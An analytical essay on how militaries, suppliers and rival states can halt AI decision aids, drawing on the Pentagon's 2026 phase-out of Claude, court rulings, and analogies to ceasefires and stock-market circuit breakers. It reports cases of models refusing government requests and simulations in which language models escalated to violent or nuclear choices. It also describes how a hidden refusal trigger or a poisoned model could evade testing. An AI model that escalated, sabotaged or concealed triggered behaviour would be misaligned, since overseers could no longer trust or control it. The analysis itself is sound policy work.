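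MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, describes how people used Maven and Claude together. Analysts found and organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. According to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder, the system suggested hundreds of targets during the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

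Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who co-wrote the aircraft identification study, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, behaved more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to weapons. That made it a decision aid in the strict sense, but it also meant that its results quickly passed into lists, briefs and people's memories.

According to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its own product, because programmers had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. No comparable substitute was ready. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) describes Claude as the only leading model on the classified networks, and says the Pentagon was reportedly still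 asking its commands how much they used it. The article's sources estimated that a replacement would take at least three months, and perhaps a year or more.

### The order of 27 February

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the technology already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the department during that time "to allow for a seamless transition" (Business Standard, 2026).

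The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon, citing operational security, wouldn't discuss whether it was still using Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

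Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, so Central Command wasn't defying him by still using it on the first day. Tangermann, in *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*, writes that commanders meant to keep using Claude until a viable replacement appeared, regardless of the order. The grace period is more interesting than the continued use, because Trump allowed it even though he was angry enough with Anthropic to threaten it with criminal consequences.

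In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told commanders they had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Applicants also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The reporting on the phase-out doesn't identify any exemptions she granted.

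The memo also told officials to begin with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, as The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports. That order makes sense if the main fear is sabotage, but those systems should come last if the main fear is losing a useful tool. The exemptions work against this order because the most critical systems are also the most likely to qualify.

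### Seven months to stop

The deadline moved twice. It was first 27 August, six months after Trump's order, and then 2 September, 180 days after the March memo. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies signed a second, almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

Each level of command then needed time to write its own order. The Air Force issued its order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, with a deadline of 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who first got instructions from this notice received them 132 days after Trump's order and had 54 days left. Even listing the affected programs was hard, because software companies build on each other's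 products and a user may not know that a program relies on Claude.

Some staff also quietly resisted the phase-out, although the strikes on Iran are not evidence of this. Air Force Times describes some who delayed because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and others who prepared to return to it once the dispute ended. Other staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

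On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources, however, said the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Michael may have meant Palantir's standard workflows, while some commands kept their own, but nobody has confirmed that.

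On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the department used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and added supply-chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses to permit to the exclusions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. His answer is narrower than the October statement, since it leaves room for some use elsewhere in the department.

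By the Pentagon's own account, the withdrawal took up to 220 days. It took that long because the Pentagon wanted the work to continue throughout and wasn't willing to lose the software's help in the meantime. It had not accused Claude of picking the wrong targets. If it had found such a fault, it could probably have cut most users off within a day and accepted slower targeting. As a force depends more on a decision aid, a quick halt disrupts more of its work, and a fault has to look worse before a commander will order one.

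As CBS News and Breaking Defense describe them, the two memos deal with removing products, not with rechecking what Claude had already produced. That is reasonable in a dispute over contract terms. But according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Michael had also worried aloud that a rogue developer might "poison the model". Anyone who thought this had happened would want to check the old target lists and the code Claude had helped write.

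Kahn expects that staff who switch from Claude to another model will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, which adds to the risk of automation bias. When the halt isn't urgent, a headquarters can run both models for a few weeks and have analysts look at every disagreement. If each model wrongly answers "is this a launcher?" for 5% of images, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of the images, and analysts who check only those will see 95% of the new model's mistakes. Models that learned from the same images will share many mistakes, so the analysts will see far fewer of the new model's.

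### An easier tool to block

The US Army stopped using another decision aid much faster. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that any part of the Pentagon could use for unclassified work. On 17 April 2025 the Army blocked it on its own networks, citing cybersecurity and data governance.

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* confirms that the NIPRGPT chatbot had an authorisation to operate. The Army could still block it, and did, because one service's approval doesn't oblige another to run the program. Each network owner can act alone, which helps anyone who wants to halt a tool. But the Army's block didn't affect the chatbot on Air Force networks, where it stayed in use for eight more months.

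Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the block followed the launch of the Army's own replacement in May, but that conflicts with the April date, so it is unclear whether soldiers had another tool from the first day of the block. No air campaign depended on NIPRGPT. The Space Force had already paused web-based tools such as ChatGPT in 2023 over data security, according to KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief who was by then selling a rival platform, called the pause "a very short-sighted decision" in Stars and Stripes (2023). Whether or not he was right, a pause is least disruptive before people have built anything on the tool.

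The Air Force then retired NIPRGPT itself at the end of 2025, months ahead of plan, after the Pentagon launched a department-wide platform called GenAI.mil. About 700,000 people had used the chatbot. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that shortly before the shutdown, the Air Force had not yet given them concrete guidance on securing the data they had stored there. Such data could include the only record of what the chatbot had told someone, so a force should copy it before switching a system off.

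### Finding what the software left behind

When a targeting aid turns out to be faulty, the headquarters should freeze the strike list before it touches the software. Suppose an aid proposes 1,000 targets a day, and each one takes four hours to get from proposal to strike. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery gave CBS News similar figures for the Iran campaign, although he said that forces struck most of the targets, not all. The number on their way to a strike at any moment is:

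targets in progress = targets per hour × hours from proposal to strike = (1,000 / 24) × 4 ≈ 167

If an administrator switches off the aid at noon and does nothing else, up to 167 more strikes can follow by four o'clock.

Once the list is frozen, the staff can pull out every target that came from the faulty version, trace where other people copied it, and recheck the earliest planned strikes first. This works only if each target carries a label naming the program and version that produced it, and labels are sometimes lost when targets are copied. If each copy has a 90% chance of keeping the label, only about 66% of targets still have one after four copies. The allied headquarters installed version 4.2 on a Monday, so a safer rule would treat every unlabelled target entered since that Monday as doubtful. The staff would recheck some good targets unnecessarily, but they would catch the six that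 the liaison officer copied into the artillery system.

Withdrawing a decision aid also requires a record of who saw what. In September 2025 an Army security official wrote in a memo about prototype command software from Anduril and Palantir that "we cannot see what users are doing", according to Reuters (2025). Anduril replied that the memo was out of date, and the Army says it has since reduced the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). The official was worried about spies, but the same gap would also prevent anyone from finding the officers who had read a false report.

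A recheck has to use evidence that the faulty program didn't supply. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine suggests that AI may compare target data from several platforms to corroborate it. In the pipe-truck example, a program that did this would find the same six launchers on the map and in the artillery system and report that two sources agreed, although both entries came from version 4.2.

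Some targeting experts have proposed an automated check against public maps, which would be independent and fast. On 28 February a strike hit a primary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing over 170 people, most of them students. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials told The New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible. Whatever led to that strike, it is sensible to check a doubtful target list against a map that marks schools. This check wouldn't help the farmers, since no map shows where a truck is parked.

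The one-page briefs are the hardest outputs to withdraw. A brief might say "launchers active in the northern valley" without mentioning version 4.2, and a general who read it may already have moved a battalion in response. Someone has to send every recipient a correction that says which claims no longer have any support.

### When one headquarters stops on its own

A commander who distrusts a decision aid can usually tell the staff to stop relying on it. This is the fastest way to withdraw an aid, and the commander doesn't have to convince anyone else that it is faulty. If the allied commander hears about the pipe trucks at noon, the staff can be marking launchers by hand by 12:05.

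The other nine headquarters, however, will keep sending targets from version 4.2 to that staff, perhaps without labels. A commander who stops using the program should therefore tell the others why and ask them to mark anything that came from it. An ally may have more to lose by stopping. Some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to the BBC report, so one that stopped using it could lose some of its information about the battlefield along with the doubtful advice.

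Pressure from above can also make the choice unrealistic. One American official told Vincent about an order that staff may not bring in any work without running it "through AI at least once". The official wanted people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but an analyst in that office who came to distrust the tool would have to break a rule to stop using it. An order to use an aid should include a clear exception for anyone who has a reason to doubt it.

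### Practising without it

Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared several other companies for classified work. DefenseScoop (2026) reports eight, while *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports seven. A headquarters could swap models in minutes if a second one were already approved and tested in the same workflows.

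A second supplier protects against a dispute with the first, a bankruptcy or a fault in one model, but not against a fault in what the models share. If Maven passes the same mislabelled image to two models, both may wrongly report a launcher. The Pentagon has made the models inside Maven easier to replace, but it has become more dependent on Maven itself. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Each of those was a possible fallback. A force that retires an older system could keep it installed for a year and have someone check every month that it still works.

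The last fallback is people who can do the job by hand. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in 2015, years after dropping the subject, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. A headquarters could similarly switch off its decision aid for a day and work from raw images, paper maps and telephone calls.

Such drills take up a lot of working time. Suppose a headquarters holds one every 25 days and gets through half its usual work on those days. It then loses 2% of its yearly output, or about seven days' work. Suppose also that practice lets the staff do 50% of their usual work in a real outage, instead of 30%. Each day of outage then saves a fifth of a day's work, so the drills save more work than they lose only if the aid is out of use for more than five weeks a year. With a drill every 100 days, about nine days of outage would be enough,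 if the skills last that long between drills.

On those figures, frequent drills are hard to justify by the work they save, unless the force expects something like the 2026 phase-out. But a day of slow work in a peacetime exercise does much less harm than one in a war. The calculation also leaves out what may be the main benefit of drills. A commander who has watched the staff cope without the aid will be more willing to switch it off when in doubt.

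A headquarters that can't spare whole days could practise only the last check before a strike, in which analysts identify vehicles without the program's labels. Ten minutes a week would keep up the skill the farmers most need the staff to have. Such drills would not let people examine 1,000 targets a day by hand, so a force that relies on its aid for speed has to accept striking fewer targets during a halt.

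## Can the company that supplies the AI switch it off?

The company that built version 4.2 may learn about the pipe trucks before any commander does, because it hears from many customers. Whether it can then stop the program depends mainly on where each copy runs.

### Hosted services and isolated copies

Suppose an eleventh headquarters rents version 4.2 as an online service. Its staff send images to the supplier's computers, which return labels. The supplier can cut off access in minutes by closing the account, and the headquarters can't prevent it. The ten headquarters in the earlier example run their own copies. If their networks are closed to the outside, the supplier can ask them to stop using the software but can't switch it off. It can't switch off the copies inside the drones either.

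Some arrangements fall in between. A copy on the user's own servers may need a new licence code from the supplier every month, which works like an expiring permission that the supplier controls.

| Where the software runs | Can the supplier stop it? | What else the supplier controls |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own servers | Yes, in minutes | Every change to the service |
| The user's servers, with a monthly licence code | Yes, within a month | Training before delivery, and later versions |
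| A closed military network | No | Training before delivery, and later versions |
| A weapon with no link to the supplier | No | The same, and often spare parts |

A supplier can also change a hosted service without stopping it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests to its most capable model and, after criticism, promised to tell users when it did so. A silent downgrade could be worse for a headquarters than a cut-off, because staff would notice if the labels stopped and could identify vehicles by hand, but they might rely for days on labels that had become less accurate.

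An isolated copy can't change in this way, but it still reflects choices the supplier made before delivery. A model the supplier trained to refuse certain tasks will refuse them on a closed network too.

### The Pentagon's fear of a switch

The dispute that led the Pentagon to phase out Claude in 2026 was partly about what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. On 17 March he told a California court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do one or the other. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes both statements and sets out Anthropic's reply.

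Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, told the court in a declaration that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, he said, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. The company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone may use it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

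Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, makes the same claim about classified networks but limits it to "existing arrangements". If a future contract put the Pentagon's model on servers that Anthropic controlled, the company could switch the model off.

The government then changed its argument. A week after his first declaration, Michael filed a second one that no longer mentioned a sudden shut-off and discussed only new versions. Government lawyers later said real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They feared Anthropic might secretly build limits or faults into the next model before delivering it.

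This fear is harder to dismiss because tests can miss a rare refusal. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000 and testers try 5,000 typical requests, they have about a 61% chance of seeing no refusals ((1 − 1/10,000)^5,000). They would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A saboteur could make refusals even harder to find by having the model refuse only when a request contains something testers are unlikely to include, such as the name of a particular town.

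But any supplier could do this. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only difference the government could point to was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

### The two rulings

Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the labels in separate courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in one of the cases. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another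 supplier.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law in that case applies to "any person" and covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product and so disrupt it. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain uses, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the law in the Washington case doesn't require a bad motive.

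MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". In the majority's view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". By this reasoning, a supplier with no kill switch or other access to a delivered model can still stop it from working by having trained it to refuse certain tasks.

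*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin describes an incident in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. That incident provides little evidence about weapons, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

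The court's majority said that overly restricted models might cause operations to fail by "shutting down unexpectedly", which would be a false stop. It also said that unrestricted models might pick the wrong people to kill, which is a reason to fear missed stops. The court didn't decide which danger was worse, holding that the president and the defence secretary must make that choice.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. At the hearing in May, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

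Her objection matters for other suppliers too. A company that trained a recognition program to give no answer for blurred images would also be limiting its product on purpose. The majority was concerned with tasks that the Pentagon considers authorised under the contract, so a limit the Pentagon had agreed to would probably be safe. A cautious supplier might still leave out limits it hadn't discussed with the Pentagon, including some that would have prevented mistakes.

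On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

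### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, three months after the US government warned that Anthropic might switch off a model, the company received an export control directive from the government about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order came from the Commerce Department and the two models returned on 1 July.

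The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic halted the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality in one evening. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

It is unclear whether any government network held its own copy of either model. If one did, and the arrangement was like the one Anthropic described in court, the company couldn't have shut that copy down. The official in charge of the network would have had to do it.

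The hosted models met nearly all the conditions for a central halt. One company knew where they ran and controlled the machines, no enemy was jamming its connection, and it didn't need to find a safe state for anything in flight. The Pentagon's March order had allowed 180 days to remove Claude so that the work could continue, but in June the government accepted that the work would stop.

It is unclear whether the halt was justified. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. In a passage of its statement quoted by Lawfare, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's restrictions. The method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other companies' models could also do. This is only Anthropic's account, but if it is right, the government caused a false stop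 within hours and took 19 days to lift it.

### Satellites, cloud storage and fighter jets

Suppliers of other military technology have faced the same question, with better evidence about what happens when one of them refuses service.

Ukraine's forces depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson said that coverage near Crimea was already off and that Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on, correcting his earlier account that Musk had ordered engineers to turn it off. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk did order coverage cut late that month, during a Ukrainian advance around Kherson, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

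A communications supplier such as Starlink can also affect an AI system. If a boat needs a person to steer it, cutting the link usually ends the attack. But if an autonomous weapon has no rule for what to do when it loses contact, a company that cuts the link to stop it could leave it free to attack, with its operators unable to call it back.

In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said its review had relied on its own business records, not the customer's data.

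The cut-off came seven weeks after the report. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had moved its data elsewhere. Microsoft could refuse to take part, but it couldn't end the surveillance. A supplier would face the same limit with a targeting program if the user had time to copy its data and could rent a similar program from another company.

The F-35 fighter is closer to the isolated copy. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it, several European countries worried that the United States could disable the jets it had sold them. A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but that it would be easier to ground the jets through their mission planning system. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch. The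 Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block the aircraft remotely, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not remote-controlled.

No public evidence contradicts these denials, but the jets still depend on American spare parts, software and data about enemy radars. If a fleet of 40 lost 5% of its remaining usable jets each month after these supplies stopped, it would still have about 22 after a year. A supplier that withholds them can weaken an air force over months, but it can't stop an imminent mistaken strike.

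### Should a supplier have this power?

The strongest argument for letting suppliers switch off their AI is that users don't always want to stop when they should. A unit that has chosen to record a whole population's phone calls won't report itself. Microsoft acted after journalists investigated, and it didn't need any Israeli commander to agree.

A supplier may also know more about a fault than the officers who use the system, and its engineers are often better placed to judge whether the system is reliable enough for a given use. Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. In an email quoted in Lin's ruling, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models fail, not from second-guessing military operations.

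On the other hand, a supplier usually knows far less about what a halt would do. If it can't see what users ask a model, it can't tell whether the model is sorting mail or helping to defend a city. Voters also can't remove a chief executive who makes such a choice badly, as they can a president. After the appeals ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

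These objections are strong against a switch that a company can use during an operation, but weaker against limits that both sides know in advance, since a commander can plan around those. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond its limits. That would be a poor arrangement, because a mission could depend on whether someone at the company answered the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Michael described the call as a way to get an exception to that policy.

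Allies also face the risk that the supplier's government will order the supplier to cut off their access. The June directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, with no exception for allied officers. A European headquarters that relied on the hosted Mythos 5 would have lost it that evening because of a decision in Washington about something else.

An ally that fears being cut off by a foreign supplier will want its own copy on its own network, or a supplier at home. Either protects it, but also makes a faulty version harder to halt everywhere. If the ten headquarters had all rented version 4.2 from one supplier, the company could have stopped all of them at once from using it to mark launchers. If each has an isolated copy, someone has to persuade ten commanders to stop using it.

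### A duty to warn

One compromise is to require the supplier to warn users of a dangerous fault but let each user decide whether to stop. Suppose each headquarters has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of spotting the pipe-truck fault. A headquarters working alone would take 1,000 days on average to find it. If 200 headquarters promptly reported faults to the supplier, the supplier would get its first report in less than a week on average and could then warn the other 199.

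This works only if users report faults to the supplier, because the supplier can't see inside a closed network. Staff may hesitate to share a secret image, such as one of a burning truck, so the contract could let them send a description or a similar picture from another source.

The warning should go to a named officer with authority to halt the program, and should give the version, the fault and how certain the supplier is. The supplier could also send a small signed file that switches off only the launcher function, and the officer would decide whether to install it. To keep warnings from going unread, the contract could require a written decision within an hour, with reasons if the program stays on.

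The delay is usually tolerable for a decision aid. If the officer needs thirty minutes, an aid that proposes 1,000 targets a day will add about 21 to the list. If it takes four hours for a target to go from the list to a strike, staff still have time to remove them. In the same thirty minutes, the twelve drones would attack about six more trucks. But the supplier couldn't have stopped those drones itself, so a warning is still better than nothing.

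Suppliers may send too many warnings to protect themselves from blame. An officer who receives twenty warnings a week, only one of which matters, will soon stop reading them closely. The contract could reserve urgent warnings for faults that might kill someone and require the supplier to send the rest in a monthly list.

Other terms could reduce the fear of a sudden or hidden stop:

- The supplier lists everything it has trained the model to refuse, and the model tells the user whenever it refuses.
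- The user decides when to install a new version, and keeps the old one until the new one has passed its tests.
- A supplier that wants to leave over a disagreement about policy gives several months' notice and helps with the move.

Anthropic offered the last of these. Amodei repeatedly told the Pentagon that the company would help it change suppliers, and Anthropic promised to work for a smooth transition in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. A notice period is reasonable when the product works and the two sides disagree about its use. It would make no sense for version 4.2, which headquarters should be able to switch off the same day.

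A duty to warn does not prevent deliberate misuse, because the user already knows what it is doing. A supplier can refuse the work before delivery, withhold the next version, or object in public. But a user that already has an isolated copy can keep running it, and only people with authority over the user can make the user stop.

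## How can rival states halt their systems with no authority above them?

Every halt described so far depends on somebody with authority over the people who use the system. Two states at war have no common authority above them. Each can halt only its own weapons, and each has reason to fear that the other will keep attacking.

### A ceasefire with weapons still at sea

Suppose the pipe-truck brigade fights for a country called North, which agrees at noon with its enemy, South, that all attacks will stop at 6 p.m. North can stop the brigade's drones in time, because their permission to attack lapses within 40 minutes unless headquarters renews it. It will have more trouble stopping its navy's eight unmanned submarines, which are waiting off South's main port with orders to attack warships. Ordinary radio barely penetrates seawater, so each submarine comes up for messages only once every twelve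 hours. One came up at 11 a.m. and won't receive news of the ceasefire until 11 p.m. In the five hours after the ceasefire begins, it may torpedo a ship that left port because the fighting was over.

A weapon stops when it next receives messages or when its permission ends, whichever comes first. The ceasefire can hold everywhere only once the slowest weapon has stopped:

earliest complete ceasefire = the latest, over all weapons, of the earlier of (next contact, end of permission)

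If this submarine's permission runs until 9 a.m. the next day, North can expect it to stop at 11 p.m. But a broken antenna could keep it from receiving the order to halt, so North can promise only that it will stop by 9 a.m.

Sailing navies faced the same delay. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the war between Britain and the United States in 1814, set different deadlines for different seas. Both sides had to stop capturing ships near the North American coast twelve days after ratification, but had 120 days in the remotest waters. Each side had to return any ship it took after the deadline. In June 1815, after the longest deadline had passed, the American sloop Peacock met a British East India Company brig in the Sunda Strait. The brig's commander said the war was over, but the American captain suspected a trick and attacked. Several of the brig's crew died before the captain learned the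 truth and released the ship.

North and South could set a separate deadline for each area, as the treaty did, ending attacks on land at 6 p.m. and around the port at 9 a.m. They could also copy its rule for late attacks, since an agreed remedy gives the victim an alternative to firing back. A submarine needs a signed order from its own side to avoid the problem faced by the Peacock's captain, who had no way to check what a stranger told him.

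### Escalation at machine speed

Autonomous weapons could also start a fight that neither government wanted. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war," in which opposing systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before leaders can confer.

Suppose North and South are at peace, and both have unmanned patrol boats in a strait. A fault makes one boat fire two shots. The software on each side fires three shots for every two fired at it, and each response takes ten seconds. The tenth response, after 100 seconds, is about 115 shots, though neither government chose to escalate. If the software fired only one shot for every two, the exchange would end almost immediately. The outcome depends on these ratios, which two teams of programmers set separately, probably without knowing each other's number.

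Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program priced a biology textbook at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they raised the price roughly elevenfold every ten days, until the book cost more than $23 million. Someone had days to notice the problem and eventually did, and no buyer was harmed. In the strait, a similar loop would harm people and leave much less time to notice it.

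Language models that advise leaders could add to the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five models played national decision-makers in a simulated world. All five escalated, sometimes in sudden and hard-to-predict ways. They chose peaceful actions more often, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A later study of twelve newer models found similar risks. These were simulations with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence about how often a model advising real leaders would recommend an attack.

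A flash war remains a hypothesis, and the patrol boats would soon run out of ammunition. The greater danger is what they might hit before then. If a stray missile sinks a crewed warship in the second minute, a hundred sailors will already be dead when the leaders first speak, and reports of who fired will conflict.

### What stock exchanges do

Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. As they fell, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and mostly recovered within the hour. Even a very short pause can help if the participants are reacting mainly to each other.

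All US stock exchanges pause together when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Trading normally stops for 15 minutes at a 7% fall and again at 13%, and it ends for the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

North and South could agree in advance on a trigger for a pause. For example, any exchange of fire lasting 30 seconds could make every unmanned boat in the strait turn for home and hold fire for fifteen minutes. Nobody would have to decide during the shooting whether the other side meant it. The boats could detect the trigger with their own sensors, so the pause wouldn't depend on a message getting through.

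The rest of the comparison is much weaker. A regulator oversees the exchanges, and a pause works without traders' cooperation because the exchange's computers stop matching orders. In the strait, each navy would have to halt its own boats. Traders also see one published index, whereas North's sensors may record an attack that South's do not. Most importantly, a trader gains nothing by sending orders to a closed exchange, but a navy that keeps firing at boats that have turned for home may sink them all.

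A trigger can also speed up what it is supposed to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, the index hit the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after a pause, and regulators suspended the rule that night. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the market closed. Similarly, a captain who expected all firing to stop in ten seconds might launch everything first. Setting a low trigger helps because there is less to gain from rushing when the fighting has barely begun.

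A shared pause can't stop a system that its own operator has no effective way to halt. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, the firm had installed new code on seven of its eight trading servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated an old function that kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that customers' requests had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of its own. Its staff had no effective way to stop the system, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the losses grow faster.

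The market-wide pause never began, because at that time it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. An agreement between North and South would also fail to help the farmers with the pipe trucks, because one side can make a mistake without causing an exchange of fire. North would still need its own way to halt version 4.2, and its staff would need to know which version was faulty before they began removing software.

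### When is a pause worth keeping?

Each government has to decide whether to honour a pause without knowing what the other will do. Suppose they value one hour of the war as follows, with North's payoff first:

| | South pauses | South continues |
|---|---|---|
| North pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| North continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

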